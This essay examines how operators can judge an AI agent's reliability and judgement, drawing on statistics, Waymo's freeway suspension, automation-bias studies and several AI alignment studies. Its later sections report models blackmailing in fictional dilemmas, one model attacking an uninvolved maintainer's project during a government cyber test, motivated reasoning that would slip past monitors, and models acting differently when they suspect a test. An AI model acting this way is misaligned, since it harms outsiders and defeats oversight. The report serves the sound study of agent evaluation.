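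| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old record counts in full. One percentage point of doubt adds more than a quarter of the original distance to the miles the new version needs. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This surprising result follows from her weaker starting point. She began with 90% confidence that the old version met a very demanding target, but she is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. If she has independent grounds for confidence in the new version, she should use them too.

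The same calculation applies to a move to another city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend it to a car that has driven in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. They argue against either accepting old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that the new season is no more dangerous, because hazardous situations make up 9% of driving, down from 14% in the old season. A thousand clean scenarios from the old season then replace about 120 in the new one.

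That ratio of roughly eight to one depends on the numbers they chose, and it gets worse as the old record grows. With 200 clean scenarios in the new season, the first 1,000 from the old one raise confidence from 84% to about 90%, after which it levels off. More winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse. The example is also favourable because the new conditions are easier. An operator who moves an agent from routine tests to harder migrations would struggle to justify the same 90%. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero if there is too little confidence that the new setting is no worse.

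Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that the car doesn't change and leave software updates to future work. For an agent, that is a large gap, because a new model may behave differently on every task, including those the old one never failed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that trying to repair a fault can introduce a worse one, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. An operator therefore can't keep her old record and just remove the failures that the vendor has since fixed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that a redesign after a fatality could make the earlier fatality data obsolete.

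How much of the old record still applies depends on what has changed. If the vendor replaces the model, the operator's evidence about a separate safeguard, such as a block on deleting live data, keeps more of its value than her evidence about the model's own choices. It may still lose some value, because the new model could make mistakes that the safeguard never had to handle. If only a tool changes, the old record is still some evidence about tasks that don't use it. If the tasks change, she can keep the results for those that resemble the new work, provided she recorded them separately.

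Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine how much detail such a record needs. They model a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As long as the record is clean, it makes no difference whether the assessor distinguishes between the two, but after one failure it can make a large difference. In one comparison, an assessor who considers the type of failure needs about 1,000 times as many further clean results to restore her confidence as one who counts only the total number of failures, and in another, no amount of clean operation restores her confidence.

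The second case arises because the assessor's evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor would almost never make that particular kind of error. If the monitor makes one, she has to take seriously the possibility that it is not a good monitor. An assessor who records only "one failure" misses this and becomes too optimistic, even if she uses a conservative method. Likewise, an operator whose log shows one failure in 750 tasks needs to know whether the agent misnamed a file or overrode an instruction not to touch live data.

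Salako and Muhammad apply their results only between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions. Their example log records the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision, so that an assessor can select comparable results. An equivalent log for an agent would record the model version, the tools it had, the kind of task and the type of any failure. An operator who has recorded only that 750 tasks went well can't tell, after an update or a change in conditions, how many of them are still relevant evidence.

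## How operators learn about rare situations

A log of 750 clean tasks contains no evidence about situations that never arose in them. The claim that people have to learn about such situations on the job can mean either that some of them can't be foreseen and are discovered only in operation, or that an operator can learn how an agent handles a rare situation only by experiencing it, not by being told. Either could be true without the other. A vendor might discover a fault only because customers ran into it, and then explain it fully to everyone else in a paragraph. Or every manual might describe a situation, and operators might still fail to prepare for it until it happened to them.

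### A construction closure on Route 101

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) attributes the order to three cars entering an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

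Any one car rarely encounters a closed freeway, but roadworks are foreseeable. Similar incidents had already happened in May. The DMV acted in November because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the company's corrective steps. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second halt of the year. Operating the cars had shown in May how they responded to closures, and by November that the correction was not enough.

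This supports a weaker claim than the one about unforeseeable situations. Driving showed how the cars responded to something that anyone could have foreseen. The difference matters because engineers can test foreseeable situations in advance, for instance by putting out cones on a closed road.

The stronger claim is more plausible for combinations of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, a missing sign or a lorry blocking the view, make over a million combinations, too many for anyone to think through. But a simulator can generate combinations at random, including ones nobody had in mind, so operation is not the only way to find them. Operation may be the only way to find conditions that nobody has built into the simulator. Those conditions are hard to count, because people can't list what they haven't thought of, and after an incident almost any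 condition looks like one that somebody should have foreseen.

Operation also reveals a problem only if somebody records it. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes on surface streets. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo, the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would be missing from a crash count even if it covered freeways. People can also learn about a rare situation from somebody else's experience, as the DMV did without having anyone in the cars.

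### What one operator meets in 50 tasks

Most operators will have to learn about rare situations from other people's experience, because they supervise too few tasks to encounter them themselves. Suppose a situation comes up in 1 task in 200, and an operator supervises 50 tasks. The chance that the operator never encounters it is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%.

| Times an operator meets the situation | Operators (of 1,000) | Frequency in that operator's own record |
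|---|---|---|
| Never | 778 | 0% |
| Once | 196 | 2% |
| Twice or more | 26 | 4% or more |

The situation occurs in 0.5% of tasks, but no operator could work that out from their own 50 tasks. Most would never meet the situation and would conclude that it doesn't happen. The rest would meet it at least once in 50 tasks, a rate of 2% or more, and would think it at least four times as common as it is. Together, the 1,000 operators supervise 50,000 tasks and meet the situation about 250 times, so their combined records would give a good estimate.

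Learning how the agent handles the situation is harder still. If it gets the situation wrong one time in five, about 951 of the 1,000 operators will never see a mistake, including most of those who encounter the situation. Their combined records would contain about 50 mistakes in 250 encounters, enough to estimate the agent's error rate at roughly 15% to 25%. Combining records works only if the operators use the same agent in similar ways, notice its mistakes, and report successes as well as mistakes.

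### Decisions from experience

How people act on rare events depends on how they learnt about them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, 2004). Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which gamble to play for money.

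One of the six problems resembles an operator's decision about whether to check an agent's work. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise lose nothing. If the points were minutes, each check would take 3 minutes, and skipping it would carry a 10% chance of 32 minutes of repairs. Checking would take slightly less time on average, 3 minutes compared with 3.2. Among the students who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

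Across the six problems, the share of people choosing the better option differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction expected if people give rare events too little weight when learning by sampling. People who read a description tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are. These weightings are inferred from choices, and *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the original finding was mainly about what people chose, not about measurements of how they weight probabilities.

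Much of the difference came from which outcomes the students happened to draw. They clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 students drew that loss less often than its probability would predict, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who drew it at least as often as predicted, six took the gamble. Recent draws also seemed to matter more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

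People may seem to misjudge rare events only because they have seen too few of them, an objection that *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) attributes to Fox and Hadar. The objection is largely right. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on stated probabilities. But some of the gap remained when people's samples matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

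Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested whether people take a rare event more seriously when it is also disastrous. Students played a game over several hundred rounds. One group chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the game, and saw the results of both options every time. Both options lost 4 points on average. In the second half of the game, after seeing the large loss several times, the students still took the gamble 79% of the time. In another group, where the rare bad outcome was only a missed win, students gambled 91% of the time. Severity made people a little more careful, but they still mostly chose as if the rare loss would not happen.

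These experiments used small sums and events with probabilities of 2.5% to 20%. If an event occurs in 1 task out of 200, most operators would not have encountered it, and this would explain even more of the neglect. Other people's records can fix that part of the problem, but they may do less about operators' tendency to discount a rare event even after seeing it.

### The hot-stove effect

Hertwig's students lost nothing by sampling, but an operator samples an agent by giving it work, so a bad outcome can harm her and may lead her to stop. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot-stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The operators in the earlier example who gave up on a good agent after an early failure had the same problem.

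Suppose a situation arises in 1 task in 200 and always ends in failure, and that operators stop using the agent the first time they meet it. About 95 of the 1,000 operators will meet it within their first 20 tasks. They will distrust the agent because their own records will show a failure rate of 5% or more, at least ten times the true rate, and they won't run the further tasks that would lower it. The 778 operators who don't meet it in 50 tasks will have a clean record and may trust the agent too much.

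An operator can develop this bias without stopping altogether. Denrell (2020) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that using something less after a bad start is enough. In one example, a learner tries an option that yields zero on average. After two tries, the learner tries it ten more times if the results average above zero, but only once more if they don't, and then averages all the results.

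If the first two results average +1, ten more results will dilute them, and the final average will be about +1/6. If they average −1, a single further result will dilute them much less, and the final average will be about −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones have a larger effect on the final average. When the results have a standard deviation of 1, the final average has a mean of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time, even though the learner calculates it correctly. Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their sample, are not too pessimistic on average, but Denrell shows that most of them can still end up with an estimate that is too low.

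Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, because a learner who reacts less to a bad start is more likely to try again. But it also makes people stay longer with options that really are bad. Limiting the agent to low-risk or supervised work avoids some of this trade-off. The EconoTimes article *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo is doing something similar by continuing to test with trained specialists, so it can keep collecting evidence while its driverless freeway rides are suspended.

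### Training people with failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether operators have to experience a failure to learn from it. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

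In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that it could fail, 80% did not respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. After that single encounter, the first group did almost as well as the second when the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, with 22% and 18% failing to respond in time.

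This is good evidence that a general warning has less effect than experiencing a failure, although each group had only about a dozen people. It does not show that warnings are useless, since a few of the students who had only been warned caught the first fault the aid missed. The warning was vague, and a detailed account of how and how often the aid fails might have worked better. The students who experienced failures in training were also told about them, because the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected.

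The result seems to conflict with the finding that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them. The results may differ because Hertwig's students read exact probabilities and chose straight away, whereas Bahner's students heard a vague warning and then watched the aid succeed repeatedly. By the time the aid failed, Bahner's students were probably relying on their own experience, which contained no failures.

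What the students learnt from the failures was also narrow. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Experience of missed faults made almost no difference. It had led students to look at the system's readings more often when there was no alarm (about 19 times a minute, compared with 14), but not to check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and the effect was the reverse:

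| Failure experienced in training | Checking when there is no alarm | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | More | No change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No change | More |

Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread from one function of a component to another, but it did not in the study by Bahner and colleagues. They regard this as desirable because people can then adjust their trust in each function separately. It is desirable if the other function is reliable. If it isn't, the operator will be unprepared when it fails, because her training will have given her no reason to expect the failure.

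Experience seems to help when the same kind of failure happens again. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 88 students use a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of the students who had received the earlier one followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others.

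After the early failure, the students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even then they kept checking thoroughly, which the trust ratings alone would not have shown. On average they looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had looked at all the readings they needed to tell that it was wrong, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. Manzey's result suggests that training can still reduce the bias a great deal, at least for a few hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months and years in real work.

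### Substitutes for personal experience

Other people's records are a better guide than an operator's own experience to which rare failures happen and how often. But experiencing failures herself seems to do more than records to keep her checking. Those failures don't have to be real accidents, since the ones that had this effect in the training experiments were all staged.

Simulation can expose operators to rare situations much faster than real work does. A situation that arises once in 200 tasks would take about 2,000 real tasks to occur ten times, but an operator could meet it ten times in an afternoon in a simulator. But simulations leave out whatever their designers did not think to include, and operators may be less careful when nothing is at stake. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

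Errors can be planted in ordinary work to test the operator, but they don't show how the agent behaves in a rare situation. To learn that, the operator has to stage the situation. For example, she could copy a database, declare a freeze, and give the agent a job that would be easier if it ignored the freeze. Staging tests only the situations somebody thought of, and it doesn't show how often they arise. In Bahner's training sessions the aid missed one fault in five, and an operator who expected that rate at work might waste a lot of time on checks.

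Staging could also help Waymo, which has to show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action before the restriction can end. If its cars handled 300 staged closures without a mistake, the failure-free bound would put their error rate below 1%. But the bound would apply only to closures like the staged ones, and the cars might still fail at one with an unusual layout.

Incident reports describe real situations, including ones nobody would have thought to stage. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An operator can learn from such a list about failures she would probably never meet herself. But the count does not show how common these failures are, because it leaves out how many tasks the agents did and how often they handled similar situations well. It also omits failures that nobody noticed or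 that the company chose not to publish. By the time an operator reads about a case, she may be using a different model.

A more useful report would record that a situation arose 250 times in 50,000 tasks and the agent mishandled it 50 times. An operator could use those figures to decide whether a check was worth adding. Without them, she might overreact to a vivid story, or forget it after a few weeks of good results, much as Bahner's students seem to have discounted their warning.

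If a report describes an agent that broke a freeze, she can also recreate the case on a copy of her own systems, using her own agent with its usual permissions, and watch what it does. This gives her direct experience of a situation that someone else discovered. If the training experiments are a guide, she will then be more careful about freezes, but no more likely to notice that the agent has invented data.

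## What watching an agent reveals about its judgement in unfamiliar conditions

An operator who recreates a reported failure on her own systems learns what her agent does in that one case. Many of the cases that matter to her have never been reported, so she has to predict what the agent would do in them, usually from what she has seen it do in familiar work. How accurate her predictions are depends on the agent's judgement, meaning how it decides what to do when its instructions and earlier examples don't settle the matter.

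A short argument suggests that familiar work is a poor guide to judgement. It has two premises:

1. Supervision shows how an agent behaves in the conditions that came up.
2. Agents that judge in different ways can behave identically in those conditions.

If both premises are true, an operator may watch an agent for a long time without learning how it judges, and so be unable to tell what it will do in a new case. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is only that agents can look alike in familiar work and then behave differently elsewhere, so the practical importance of the argument depends on how often real agents do this.

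### Two agents that delete the same files

Suppose two agents tidy up at the end of each job. One deletes unused files only if it created them, while the other deletes any file that looks unused. In the operator's project, every unused file happens to be one the agent created, so both agents would delete the same files.

The operator has either the cautious agent or the tidy one, doesn't know which, and starts with even odds. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies her odds by how likely it was with the cautious agent divided by how likely it was with the tidy one. Both agents were certain to make every deletion she saw, so each deletion multiplies her odds by 1, and after a thousand they are still even. The thousand clean deletions are still useful because, by the failure-free bound, they put the failure rate in this kind of work below 0.3%, but that bound holds for both agents. If she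 moves her agent to a shared folder where one unused file in ten belongs to a colleague, the cautious agent will leave those files alone and the tidy agent will delete them all.

Watching more of the same work would not help an operator tell these two agents apart. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks shows up eventually, but the agents would still look the same after a million tasks if no task involved an unused file that belonged to someone else.

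The operator could probably tell the cautious agent from the tidy one in an afternoon. She copies the project, adds an old file that a colleague wrote, and asks the agent to tidy up. Agents are not perfectly consistent, so suppose the cautious agent would delete the colleague's file by mistake 2% of the time, and the tidy agent would delete it 90% of the time. Each row below starts from even odds that the agent is the cautious one or the tidy one.

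| Observation | Chance with the cautious agent | Chance with the tidy agent | Probability that she has the cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deletions in familiar work | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Agent leaves the colleague's file | 98% | 10% | 91% |
| Agent deletes the colleague's file | 2% | 90% | 2% |

The staged case works because she knew what to vary. Another agent might delete only files without a person's name on them, and it would pass her test if the colleague had signed the file. She could stage a case to detect that rule too, but other rules will always fit everything she has seen. At some point she has to assume that her agent treats similar cases alike.

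### Does good behaviour generalise?

That assumption is often reasonable. A colleague who has never opened other people's post will probably not start when the office moves. The operator might also object that the possible agents were never equally likely, because a rule about signed files is a strange thing for training to produce. She would then be relying on prior beliefs about how agents generalise, which could support conclusions that her observations alone can't. Whether those beliefs are right depends on what training does to a model.

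Earlier research had put models into fictional dilemmas where they could protect a goal or avoid shutdown by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, then measured how often each version acted wrongly in three such dilemmas.

Training an AI on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much material. Another version, trained on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, did as well in the test with one twenty-eighth as much text.

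The advice result supports the objection, because what the model learnt from giving advice in a chat carried over to acting alone with tools, which is a very different task.

But these results also support the second premise. The version trained on advice and the one trained on a large set of temptations behaved about equally well in the three dilemmas, so someone who had seen only the dilemmas could not have told them apart. On a broader automated assessment, the advice version did best, while training on temptations like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

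Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came mainly from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had used chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models for chat. An operator who had judged such a model accurately from chats alone would still have misjudged it as an agent. In one dilemma, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which few operators would think of as a change in conditions.

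The situations were fictional, and Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. They also accept that their tests can't rule out harmful conduct in situations they didn't test.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final training in good conduct can end up with different values if they learnt earlier from different documents about the principles they were meant to follow. This is not an exact match for an operator's situation, because she observes an agent's behaviour rather than its training. But trainers choose a model's examples, whereas an operator sees only what her work happens to bring up. If carefully chosen examples don't settle how a model will generalise, her log of an agent's actions is unlikely to show how it will.

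Some training carries over to new situations and some does not, so the objection is right about some agents. An operator who watches her agent do only familiar work can't tell whether it is one of them.

### Reliability under small changes

New conditions can be much less dramatic than a blackmail plot. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured their reliability separately from their success rate. Their twelve metrics cover whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how often and how badly it breaks rules.

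For repeated runs of one task, they score consistency as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs scores only 0.36. Robustness is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1. The changes are ones that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded instruction, a new date format or a renamed field in a tool. If an agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 72% when the operator words her instructions differently, its robustness to wording is 0.8.

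Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. Later models may have changed this, but an operator shouldn't assume that an agent that can do harder tasks will also cope better with a reworded request. The reliability metrics include whether an agent takes similar steps each time. An operator who has watched one successful run may have seen only one of several routes the agent could take.

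A single success is weak evidence of consistency. An agent that succeeds on 97% of tries, each independent of the others, would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time.

Steady behaviour makes an agent easier to predict, but it doesn't show which rule the agent follows. The tidy agent could score perfectly on consistency and robustness in familiar work, then delete a colleague's files every time. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave value alignment out of their study.

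### Explanations and answers to hypothetical questions

An operator can also try to learn how the agent makes judgements, as well as how it performs, by reading its reasons for what it did or by describing a case and asking what it would do. The best evidence on both methods comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing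 to do with the test, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anyone who had watched three runs chosen at random would have had a nearly even chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the moment just before that attack. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

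After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. Those three are not matters of judgement in this report's sense, because the instruction had already ruled out attacking.

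Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would harm real people, and Mythos 5 was the worst case. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three models.

An operator who had described this case to Mythos 5 as a hypothetical would probably have received a reassuring answer and wrongly predicted how it would act. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they don't know enough about that training to check. Kutasov and colleagues earlier found a similar divide between chats and work with tools.

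A model's answers to open questions about its values may help operators compare it with other models, even if they don't predict what it will do in the middle of a hard task. Among the experimental models in *Teaching Claude Why*, those that gave better answers to such questions also did better in the blackmail test. But the answers depend on wording, since models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and when asked what "you" think.

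An agent's explanations can also mislead by citing evidence that doesn't support its conclusion. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of justification for this that they considered clearly invalid, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. A human developer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Since the file was about as likely either way, by Bayes' rule it should not have changed the odds.

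All of the clearly invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". A reviewer who reads such reasoning may find the actions acceptable, and the researchers report that one of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the runs that ended in an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm, so a reviewer would have had no stated concern to notice.

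But a model's reasoning can also reveal a difference that isn't visible in its actions. In a second study, which used 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 completed an attack on an outsider. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and sometimes prepared an attack. An operator who counted only completed attacks would have seen no difference between the models, but GPT-5.5 seems more likely to go further when the obstacles are smaller.

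This is probably the closest real counterpart to the cautious and tidy agents, but the comparison depends on taking the models' reasoning at face value. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that they can't verify that reasoning and that many transcripts contained a mixture of reasons, but say they could not have understood the incident without it. They could read the models' full reasoning, which an ordinary operator may not be able to do.

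### Staged tests that the agent recognises

A staged test lets operators see what an agent does instead of relying on its own account, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 carried an attack through in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference in attacks came from better judgement and how much from recognising the test.

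Suspecting a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tools' output was fabricated, and it completed an attack in 32%. It might have held back if it had believed the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misconduct in simulations as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real people.

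In the file example, a pass is much weaker evidence if the agent sometimes recognises the test. Suppose the tidy agent recognises the staged case half the time and, when it does, leaves the colleague's file alone. It will then leave the file in 55% of tests instead of 10%, so a pass raises the probability that the operator has the cautious agent to only 64%, rather than 91%.

Repeating the test helps if the tidy agent recognises each copy by chance, in which case three passes raise the probability to 85%. But suppose it is equally likely to recognise every test of this design or none. Three passes then raise the probability only to 65%, and repeating the same test will not raise it much further. The operator would probably learn more from a test with a different design.

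When an agent can recognise some tests, a failed test loses much less of its value than a passed one. If the agent deletes the colleague's file, the probability that it is the cautious one falls to about 4%, even if the tidy agent recognises half of the tests. The operator would need to be more careful about interpreting a failure only if she thought the cautious agent might delete files more freely when it thought they were fake.

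Training can also spoil a test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in a test makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it elsewhere. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the benchmarks. The vendor is unlikely to have trained on a case that an operator staged herself, and a copy of her real project may look less like a test than a simulation that a researcher built from scratch.

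### Limited capability as a ground for trust

An operator can trust an agent for now, whatever its judgement, if the agent could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Much of the present confidence in advanced models seems to rest on this lack of capability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that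 its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and based only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed it but did neither. METR's conclusion concerns catastrophes, so it does not mean that an agent is too weak to wipe a company's database.

An agent's inability to cause harm is a weaker ground for trust than its good judgement, because capability changes quickly. An agent will bypass a safeguard only if it is both willing and able to do so. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent would bypass a safeguard if it could, and a 1% chance that it can. If the two are independent, the risk is 0.1%. If she switches to a more capable model and the second probability rises to 50%, the risk rises to 5%, even though the agent's judgement is no worse than before.

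She can't predict this from her clean record. While the agent is unable to bypass the safeguard, its log looks the same whether or not it would bypass it given the chance. This inability is another reason agents with different judgement can look alike.

The AISI scenarios offer some evidence that this happens. Opus 4.8 carried an attack through in 8% of runs, while the more capable Mythos 5 did so in 60%. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think that falling practical barriers may partly explain the increases. Anthropic's newest models don't follow this pattern, but they also suspected a test most often.

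*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on newer and harder tasks. The paper estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold in a year. At that rate it would reach 100 hours in about seven months, so an operator who feels safe because some harmful project would take a skilled person that long would soon lose that reason.

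Establishing what a model can't do is also becoming harder. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 before the model's release, but could not use them to put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The review appeared nearly four months later, in November. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues estimate, capability would have doubled in the meantime.

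Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its report, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would be particularly difficult for an operator, because she would have no intermediate cases in which to notice it.

### Supervising work beyond one's expertise

So far the operator has been able to recognise bad conduct, but many people use agents for work they can't do themselves. In *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, Eisele (2026) uses the repair of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to argue that it isn't enough to confirm that a change worked. In his view, how much authority to give an agent also depends on how well the person knows the task, how much damage a mistake could do, whether they could recover from it, and who else relies on the system.

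Lack of expertise makes underdetermination worse. Suppose the operator can't tell whose files are whose. Her agent deletes a colleague's old file, the disk has more space, and every program still runs, so she counts the job as a success. Because she doesn't know the file was a colleague's, she misses evidence from real work that she could have used to work out which agent she had.

In the file example, suppose a novice would notice a wrongly deleted file only 10% of the time. She would then see nothing wrong in 91% of cases involving a colleague's file with the tidy agent, and in 99.8% with the cautious agent. One such case with no visible problem raises the probability that she has the cautious agent from 50% to 52%. For an expert who always noticed wrong deletions, it would rise to 91%. The novice would need to see about 25 cases with no visible problem to become as confident as the expert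 is after one.

An operator who doesn't know the agent's field will also find it hard to set up a useful test. Anyone can see that it might matter who owns a file, but a shopkeeper whose agent does the accounts may not know that two similar-looking expenses need different treatment, so she wouldn't think to test whether the agent distinguishes between them. If she asks the agent which cases to test, she is relying on the judgement she wants to examine.

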